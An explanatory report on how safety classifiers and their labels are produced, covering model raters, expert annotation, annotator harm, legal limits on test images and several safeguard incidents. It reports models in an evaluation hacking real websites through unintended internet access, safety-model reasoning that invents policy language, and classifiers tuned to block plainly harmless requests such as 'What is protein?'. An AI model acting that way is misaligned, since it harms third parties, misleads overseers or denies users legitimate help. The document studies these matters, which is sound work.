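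Several other rules are also clear but far too broad. One forbids visible internal organs, another forbids any image of a person taking a shower or bath, and a third forbids two people touching each other on a bed. None of the 14 rules has an exception for medicine, art or news, so the surgery photograph breaks the rule on organs, and a photograph of an elderly couple asleep in each other's arms breaks the rule on beds. A developer could add an exception as another condition, such as "AND the image does not show medical treatment", but would then have to define medical treatment.

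Rewriting a rule is therefore most useful for matters of degree, if the threshold is visible to a rater. CLUE did worse on some rules that still required judgement. It missed 22.5% of the images of partly decayed bodies and wrongly flagged a fifth of the borderline images for the rule on deaths from weapons. Rewriting can't supply missing context, and it can settle a dispute about a label only because whoever approves the new wording has chosen one of the competing interpretations.

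### Giving the policy to the model at run time

A developer can also leave the policy as ordinary prose and give it to a model with each item to be labelled. OpenAI released two text-only models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. They reason about the developer's policy before giving a label, and the developer can change the policy without retraining them.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the labels for all the policies were right. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of items, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model.

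The scores understate how accurate the models are on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. A model that labelled each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 0.86⁵ = 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says that reasoning about every item is slow and takes a lot of compute. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning in recent launches.

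To save compute, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner assesses. If these classifiers miss an edge case, Safety Reasoner never assesses it against the detailed policy. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where a well-explained label matters more than speed.

Reviewers need to check the model's explanations too. OpenAI warns that its reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. A reviewer who reads a persuasive argument for exempting an image or text should therefore check that the policy contains the exception.

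A run-time policy can handle written exceptions, and a developer can quickly add a rule for an unforeseen case. But the rule helps only if it changes the model's labels, and Alloula and colleagues found that text raters often kept to their default safety standard. If the policy is vague, the model still returns a label, based on an interpretation that may not have been approved by anyone at the company.

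### Pairs of images that differ in one detail

A developer can change only the detail that decides an image's label to test whether a rater is applying the policy or just reacting to the general scene. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,510 pairs of images built this way, each with one image that breaks a policy and an edited copy that does not.

The pipeline started with unsafe images from LlavaGuard, a dataset that includes explanations of why each image is unsafe. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for removing the unsafe feature with as little change as possible, and an image-editing model made four versions. GPT-4o then answered about five yes-or-no questions on each edited image to check that the right detail had changed and the rest had not. For example, it rejected one edit for unnecessarily changing a flag's appearance.

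The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers reviewed the rest and rejected 23% of those, which left about 22 usable images from every 100 attempts. Without this review, nearly a quarter of the accepted edits would have been faulty.

Eight vision-language models then judged the images with the policy in the prompt. Gemma 3 4B was the most accurate at 73.0%, while GPT-4o scored 63.1%. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's published precision and recall imply that it missed 61% of the unsafe images and flagged 13% of the safe ones. Across the models, the most common error on a pair was to call both images safe.

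The models did only slightly better on ordinary LlavaGuard images than on the nearly identical images. Helbling and colleagues describe the difference as about five percentage points, but the accuracy figures in their table differ by an average of 3.3 points. GPT-4o, for example, scored 68.1% on the ordinary images. The models therefore had trouble applying these policies in general.

Some of the errors may arise before the model applies the policy. LLaVA 1.5, one of the tested models, uses CLIP to turn an image into numbers. The two images in a pair often produced very similar numbers, and LLaVA made more mistakes on pairs whose numbers were more similar. Clearer wording can't correct an error if the deciding detail barely affects those numbers.

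The team also trained simple classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class and found that adding the edited safe versions improved performance on other LlavaGuard images. This is probably because the pairs help the classifier identify which feature matters, which is hard to learn from so few examples. The advantage may shrink with more training data.

The pairs are less useful for testing exceptions. The policies allow educational and historical images, but the edits make an image safe by removing the blood or weapon. To test an exception for medicine, a developer would have to keep the blood and change the setting from a street to an operating theatre. Testing matters of degree requires a series of images with gradually increasing amounts of blood, and someone must still decide where violations begin.

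### Sending uncertain cases to experts

Human experts can decide cases near the edge of a policy, but they can't examine every image or advertisement. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google Ads chooses the cases that experts see. Krause and Chang don't say whether the advertisements contained images, so their post is evidence about a method of choosing cases to label, not about multimodal models specifically.

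A language model first labels a large set of advertisements, for instance as clickbait or harmless. The system groups the flagged and harmless advertisements separately by similarity and looks for groups that overlap. Within these, it finds pairs of very similar advertisements with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritizes those that represent a larger part of the collection.

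The team uses some of the expert labels to train the model and the rest to test it, then repeats the process. Training stops when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or when it no longer improves.

Krause and Chang compared this expert method with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. They tested Gemini Nano models of two sizes on two tasks. The expert method used about 400 training labels and 250 test labels for the simpler task, and about 250 training labels and 150 test labels for the harder one. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

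| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved substantially with far fewer labels, while the smaller one hardly changed. Going from 100,000 labels to 400 or 250 is a 250- to 400-fold reduction. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

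Well-chosen cases, better labels and a more even balance (about 40% violations instead of 5%) could each explain why the expert sets led to an improvement. To separate these effects, the team would need experts to label a random sample of the same size, or crowd workers to label the chosen cases. Krause and Chang say experts need a kappa above 0.8 for their labels to reliably outperform crowdsourced ones, which suggests that vague instructions could cancel the benefit.

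Even policy experts have to interpret some advertisements, so Krause and Chang don't assume that each one has a single true label. They treat agreement among experts as the highest level a model can reach. On the simpler task, the gap between the larger model's 0.56 and the experts' 0.81 comes mainly from errors that a better model might avoid. The gap between 0.81 and perfect agreement includes the experts' own mistakes, as well as disputes that a better model can't settle.

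This method can help with exceptions, thresholds and unforeseen situations, provided the experts have authority to interpret the policy. But they see only cases where the model labels similar items differently. If it labels every example of a new kind of violation harmless, there may be no conflicting labels nearby to alert the experts. The search for borderline images in ShieldGemma 2's pipeline had a similar weakness when both models made the same mistake.

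### When informed people disagree

Experts hired by one company may agree with each other more than the people affected by its policy do. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied this with DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 generated images and their prompts. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Participants rated on a five-point scale how harmful each image was to themselves and how harmful others would find it.

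Agreement was low, with a reliability coefficient of 0.24. The team chose these images because trained policy raters had disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

The average differences between groups were small. When rating harm to themselves, women gave a higher score than men with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. Differences this small can still change labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images concerning bias, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that the comparison panels were likely to pass.

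A company could therefore change about 6% of its labels on bias by hiring different annotators, even if the policy stayed the same and nobody made a careless mistake. Most of the disagreement is within these groups, though. A developer who recruited one person from each group would capture some of the range of opinion, but couldn't assume that each person represented their group.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared the most common answer from these raters with labels from trained policy raters and two image classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three did not flag many of the bias images that the wider group considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues call these false negatives, which assumes that the wider group was correct. But a policy rater might have correctly applied a narrow policy, in which case the dispute is about whether the policy should be broader.

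To see whether a model could reproduce the range of human opinion, the team had a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model rate the images as a member of each group. The correlation between the model's ratings and the group's averaged 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. When the model was given no information about the group, the correlation was only 0.024. Adding examples made almost no difference.

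The improvement is hard to interpret because a correlation of 0.024 means that the original ratings were almost unrelated to human judgements of harm. The longer prompt may simply have made the model better at the task. The correlations were also similar for every group, and each compares a simulated group only with the people it represents. A test of whether the model captured a group's distinctive view would check whether its simulated ratings matched that group better than they matched the others. A larger model might do better, but this one could not replace a varied human panel.

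### What a single machine label leaves out

If a pipeline stores only "violation" or "harmless", it treats a disputed image exactly like an obvious one. Suppose that 60% of informed people would call the cartoon a violation. The probability that most of a randomly chosen panel of five would do so is

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.68

About one panel in three would give the opposite label. A model rater might label the cartoon a violation every time, which would make the label look certain even though it repeats one interpretation. The label also doesn't record whether the objections came mainly from the group shown in the cartoon or from people with no connection to that group.

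A platform has to show or block an image even when people disagree about it. But the developer can keep the individual ratings and the reasons for them, and make the decision separately. A model rater's score cannot replace those ratings unless the developer has checked that it matches the split among human raters.

### What happens when the policy changes

Suppose a company that bans images of internal organs adds an exception for medical education. A model rater can relabel the affected images sooner than annotators could, but either way the company must retrain its classifier. If the classifier instead read the policy at run time, the company would only have to edit the text. Maginative reports that gpt-oss-safeguard cuts the time for such a change from weeks to hours.

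Even with an edited prompt, someone at the company has to decide whether the exception for medical education covers an advertisement for cosmetic surgery, a veterinary operation or a horror film set in a hospital. Human annotators might ask about such cases before continuing. A model rater will usually label them all immediately, and the company may not notice that it has left the decision to the model.

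Old test labels can also make the new classifier look worse. If 30 images in a test set of 1,000 show organs for medical education and were labelled as violations under the old rule, a classifier that applies the new exception perfectly would score 97%, while one that ignores it could score 100%. The company therefore has to find and relabel these images before it can tell whether the change worked.

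A model could label the old images under both versions of the policy and send those whose labels differ to human reviewers. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the images whose labels stayed the same, because if the model ignored the new exception, no labels would change and it would send them no images.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a set of text it had labelled in 2022. Its internal policies had changed since then, so it adapted one of them for the test. Google instead changed the labels, relabelling part of *UnsafeBench* for ShieldGemma 2. In both cases, the score applies only to that combination of policy and labels.

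### Claude Fable 5 and deliberate over-blocking

Some developers deliberately block uncertain cases. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added text classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and users are told when this happens. A false positive therefore often leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

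When it made Fable 5 available again after a withdrawal, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers cover.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
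| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, installing patches | Allow, though some false positives occur |

Labels in the high-risk category depend on context that the request may not contain. Someone hired to break into a company's systems and report the weaknesses may ask for the same help as a criminal. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorization. The request alone can't prove either, so clearer wording or a better rater wouldn't solve the problem, though checking users' identity and authorization might.

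The low-risk category falls largely within what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, it blocked almost all queries at launch because it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic.

Ordinary users' plainly harmless questions sometimes triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model the day after the launch, but that Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article appeared. Anthropic says it is working to make the safeguards more precise. Similarly, OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them later, according to Help Net Security's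 *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

The protein question is plainly harmless, but Anthropic may have intended to block it at launch. If a developer used the blocked requests as training examples of violations, the next classifier would learn that basic biology breaks the policy. It would be safer to record separately whether a request violates the policy and whether the system blocked it. The developer could then reduce the safety margin by changing a threshold, without relabelling any requests.

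Some labels can also become outdated while the policy stays the same. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, a forbidden request can become allowed. Anyone who reuses the old label needs to know when the rater assigned it and what other models could do at the time.

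## Cost, harm to annotators, legal limits and current practice

Factors other than accuracy may lead a developer to replace annotators with a slightly worse automated rater, or to keep them when an automated rater does equally well. Annotation costs money, can harm annotators' health and gives outside workers access to models that the developer wants to protect. But someone has to be responsible for deciding what the policy means. The law also restricts who may make or view some images.

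### The price of a label

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reports that under contracts from late 2021, OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The annotators, in Kenya, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. They told Perrigo that they labelled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Each labelled passage therefore cost OpenAI between $0.45 and $0.75 by the workers' account, or about $1.60 by Sama's.

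At those prices, three human labels for each of the roughly 150,000 images in ShieldGemma 2's training set would cost between $200,000 and $720,000, which Google could easily afford. Time is more of an obstacle, because 50 annotators working at the faster rates would need 36 to 60 working days, and Google would have to repeat part of the work whenever its policy changed.

Cost matters more for live traffic, where the volume is far too large for people to review. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain that Claude can assess its own conversations cheaply because it has already processed them and still holds the intermediate results in memory. An assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. Claude also scores each conversation's priority for human review, which helps Anthropic decide how to use its reviewers' time.

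Machine labels aren't always this cheap. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, for example, takes a lot of compute. Human labelling also costs less when a developer needs fewer labels. At a hypothetical $20 each, the 400 or so expert labels that Google Ads used to train a model for one task would cost about $8,000.

If people accept that annotators are unnecessary, developers save money and annotation companies such as Appen and Scale AI lose business. Neither Google's ShieldGemma 2 paper nor Appen's studies directly compare human and machine labels, a comparison that could have weakened each company's case.

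### Harm to the people who look

In 2024, the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya assessed 144 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya. According to CNN's *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators* (2024), he found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. They had volunteered for the assessment as part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, and there was no comparison group. We therefore can't infer from the figure how common the disorder is among moderators in general, or how much of it came from the images and how much from the working conditions. The assessments are still evidence of serious illness in many people who did this work.

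Those moderators judged what users had posted. Red-teamers may face different strains, because some deliberately provoke a model into producing racist or sexist material. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for a research workshop, suggests that the hazards vary widely with how a company employs its red-teamers.

Automation reduces this harm only if people see fewer violations, and showing them fewer images doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a developer has 10,000 images, 2% of which are violations, and a rater with the error rates from the audio study in *SARSteer*.

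| What people look at | Images seen | Violations seen |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | 10,000 | 200 |
| Every image the rater flags | about 1,540 | 197 |
| A random check of 135 flagged and 300 passed images | 435 | about 17 |

Reviewing only the flagged images cuts labour by 85% but barely reduces annotators' exposure to violating content. The work also becomes more intense, because about one image in eight is a violation instead of one in 50. To reduce exposure, the developer has to accept most of the rater's decisions without human review and have people check only a sample. That conflicts with the practice of sending experts the hardest cases, many of which are also unpleasant.

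Employers can also reduce harm while keeping human annotators, for example by limiting their hours, blurring images until an annotator needs the detail, and paying for counselling. These measures make human annotation easier to defend ethically, but also more expensive.

### Outside workers and dangerous models

Annotators who rate a model's answers need access to the model, sometimes without all its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) disclosed a large safeguard failure on its annotation platforms. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

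About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. According to Constantin, Anthropic says in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

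*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, and *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French press account from Clubic, give the same numbers of people and exchanges as the press account. Constantin's headline is easy to misread because the 133 million exchanges were all the traffic on the platforms, and most had nothing to do with weapons.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed in that period and flag harmful biological content. At one minute per exchange, a person would have needed about 1,200 working years to do the same job. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other conversations. Clubic reports that a manual review covered those 62 and a sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. The review found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of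 conversations that might have had both legitimate and harmful uses.

The result is reassuring about the 62 conversations but less so about the rest. Even if a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts showed no misuse, misuse could still be present in up to about 10% of them overall. If contractors took part in those exercises, a malicious one would have been hard to spot, because their job was to ask for dangerous information. Sonnet may also have missed harmful exchanges, and people would have to check transcripts it passed to find out how many.

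In a separate incident in April 2026, some contractors at a data-labelling company exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not released to the public, and used it outside their assigned tasks. Clubic reports that the access lasted several weeks, including two with Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of hearing about it from outside the company. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. The commentator thezvi agrees that weapons use is unlikely and worries more about someone using the access to copy the model's abilities.

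These incidents are a good argument for giving fewer people access, but a weaker one for giving no one access. The first came from a wrong setting and poor vetting, and Anthropic could have prevented much of the exposure by fixing either. A small group of well-vetted employees can label sensitive answers with far less risk than 50,000 contractors.

Automated testing also creates security risks. Anvil, Anthropic's automated attacker, needs a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. In another case that thezvi describes, models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Removing contractors would not have prevented this, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

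### Accountability, expertise and whose judgement counts

When a platform removes a news photograph as gore, the photographer may want to know who made that decision and why. A model can give a reason, but it can't take responsibility for its interpretation of the policy. If nobody at the company has reviewed the disputed cases, the managers responsible for the policy may not know how the model applies it.

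An annotator at an outsourcing firm who labels hundreds of items a day isn't accountable in this sense either. She usually can't change the policy, and users never learn who she is. Accountability requires a few people who have the authority to interpret the policy and who read enough cases to know how their rules work in practice. A company may or may not have such people, whether it keeps thousands of annotators or replaces most of them.

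The loss of expertise is harder to prevent. People learn to judge borderline images partly by judging many ordinary ones, and a company that stops training annotators may later have nobody who can check its rater competently. Some subjects also require professional knowledge. Anthropic pointed out in a paper of 13 November 2026, described by Business Standard, that a model refusing every question about suicide may do well on a test of refusals while failing someone who needs an empathetic answer and directions to human help. Anthropic recommends that psychologists, biologists and other specialists help define what counts as harmful and what a good answer looks like.

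The argument holds only if the present workforce has this expertise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that most red-teamers employed by developers have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics. Keeping such a team only to preserve expertise would therefore preserve too little. A company would do better to hire a smaller team of specialists and have them regularly label random samples, which would keep them in practice and check the rater.

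In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a related test, TASTE, which measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Business Standard reports that the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. It's hard to say how poor this is without knowing how often the researchers agreed with each other, and judging a research proposal is very different from labelling an image. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that labels well can also replace the people who design and check the labelling.

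*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie et al., 2024) describes red-teaming as a hidden system of values inside new tools, and argues that researchers need to study how people make its judgements and who those people are. The article calls for research and doesn't measure how much a different workforce would change the results. The panels of image raters from different groups give some idea of that.

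Although a model rater has no gender or nationality, it applies a standard that comes from its developer's training data and policies. One model can also apply its standard across more projects than any one group of annotators could. GPT-4o scored the attacks in *ARMS*, checked the edited images in *SafetyPairs* and rated the answers in Zhang and colleagues' multilingual study of distillation. If GPT-4o is too lenient about some kind of harm, that leniency affects all three projects.

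Human annotation has this problem too, because a company chooses whom to hire and tells them how to read the rules. But the company can recruit different people when it suspects that a group's view is missing. With an automated rater, it can rewrite the instructions or switch models, but several models may share the same defaults.

### Test images that the law forbids

Developers can't simply generate child sexual abuse material to test whether an image model will produce it or a classifier will catch it. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the UK even when they are AI-generated. Automating the search for prompts or the rating of outputs doesn't solve this, because the developer would still create an illegal image whenever a prompt succeeded.

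A developer can check whether a model refuses a written request without letting it generate anything, but this doesn't show what the model would produce if the refusal failed. Matching uploads against a database of known abuse images avoids the need for new test material, but it misses newly made images, including those a generator produces.

The UK has created a way to authorise testing. *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), an article by the campaign group CARE, describes the plan to let technology companies and child protection charities act as authorised testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), by the Home Office minister who introduced the amendments, extends the proposal to extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

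The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as its effective date. The Act lets the Secretary of State permit testing through regulations, and even after the Act takes effect, a developer needs that permission before it can rely on the defence.

The same Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised for child sexual abuse material. The government says this offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. The testing power can also allow approved organisations to possess these generators, for example to learn what the generators can do.

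In the United States, federal law treats a computer-generated sexual image that is indistinguishable from one of a real child as child pornography. As of 2025, the federal statutes had no exception for developers who make or keep such images for safety testing. A developer with teams in the UK and the US would need to comply with both countries' laws, and UK authorisation would not protect it from US prosecution.

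The same law can apply to human data collection. Perrigo reports that in February 2022 Sama delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images to OpenAI in a pilot project, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had not wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it had not opened them. Sama ended its work for OpenAI months early.

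### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, far more than a small classifier such as ShieldGemma 2 needs. The testing is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms, such as those to public health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore comply with Article 55 without testing every rule in its ordinary content policy.

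The Digital Services Act covers a later stage, after a platform has decided to remove a post, suspend an account or leave reported content online. Article 20 requires platforms, except small ones, to let users complain about these decisions for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform can't decide them by automated means alone.

Neither article requires people to write the attacks, label the training images or make the platform's original decision. They also don't require a developer to compare its model rater with human annotators. A company could train a classifier entirely on machine labels, use it to remove photographs automatically and comply with Article 20 by having staff supervise the complaints.

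Complaints are a poor substitute for checking a random sample of the classifier's decisions. Complaints from users whose posts were removed can reveal false positives, but many of these users won't complain. Violations that the classifier misses are found only if someone reports them. Article 15 of the same law requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which gives them a reason to collect some independent labels.

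### How developers divide the work

In 2026, the large developers say they use both automated and human work, but their descriptions are often too general to show who labels images. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, combines scalable automated tests with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. Google also combines automated tests with manual red-teaming of its Gemini models, and ShieldGemma 2 remains the more specific example of its approach to images.

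Anthropic's recent advice is to have models run much of the testing. Specialists define the behaviour to test. One model plays the user and adapts to the tested model's replies, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that, in live use, Claude's assessments of its own conversations have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

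The company has nevertheless relied on a very large number of people. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying it trained Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors, and partly on data it generated itself. The 50,000 people on its feedback platforms show that this work continued well into 2026. Many of them probably rated helpfulness or other qualities rather than safety, so their number doesn't show how many people label violations.

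Meta's 2024 paper *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, by Chi, Karn and colleagues, gives a more specific account, for a classifier of conversations about images. People wrote the prompts that accompanied the images, Llama models generated the answers, and either people or Llama 3.1 405B supplied the labels. Meta may have changed this arrangement since then, including for its newer Muse models.
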